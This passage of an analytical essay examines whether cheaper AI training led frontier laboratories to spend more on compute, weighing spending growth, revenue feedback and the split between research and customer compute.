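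The leading laboratories spent much more instead. Anthropic, for instance, paid more than 20 times as much for compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The expansion did not slow after Interconnects pointed in 2025 to Microsoft's freeze on some data-centre projects as a possible sign that companies expected less from further research.

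That rules out the idea that these companies only want to reach a fixed score. Longer trends support this too. If efficiency has improved about threefold a year, companies content with a fixed score would have cut the compute of their training runs by two thirds each year. Instead, they increased it four- or fivefold a year.

It is much harder to show that cheaper training *caused* the extra spending. Spending was already growing fast before DeepSeek's release, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Better models also bring in revenue that helps pay for more machines. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and note that the laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year. This loop could raise spending even in the logarithmic case, where efficiency alone does not change purchases.

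The totals also include the compute that companies use to serve customers. A proper test needs figures for spending on research compute alone over several years, but Cunningham and colleagues found estimates only for single periods. Interconnects suggests watching how companies divide their compute between research and customers. If a little more research compute brought very rapid progress, companies would put research first. A falling research share would therefore suggest they see no such returns, though it could also just mean they have more customers.

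A strong rebound would weaken Kythe's inference that researchers who neglected training tricks had compute to spare. A frontier laboratory that adopted all those tricks might have bought more machines, because each machine would have achieved more.
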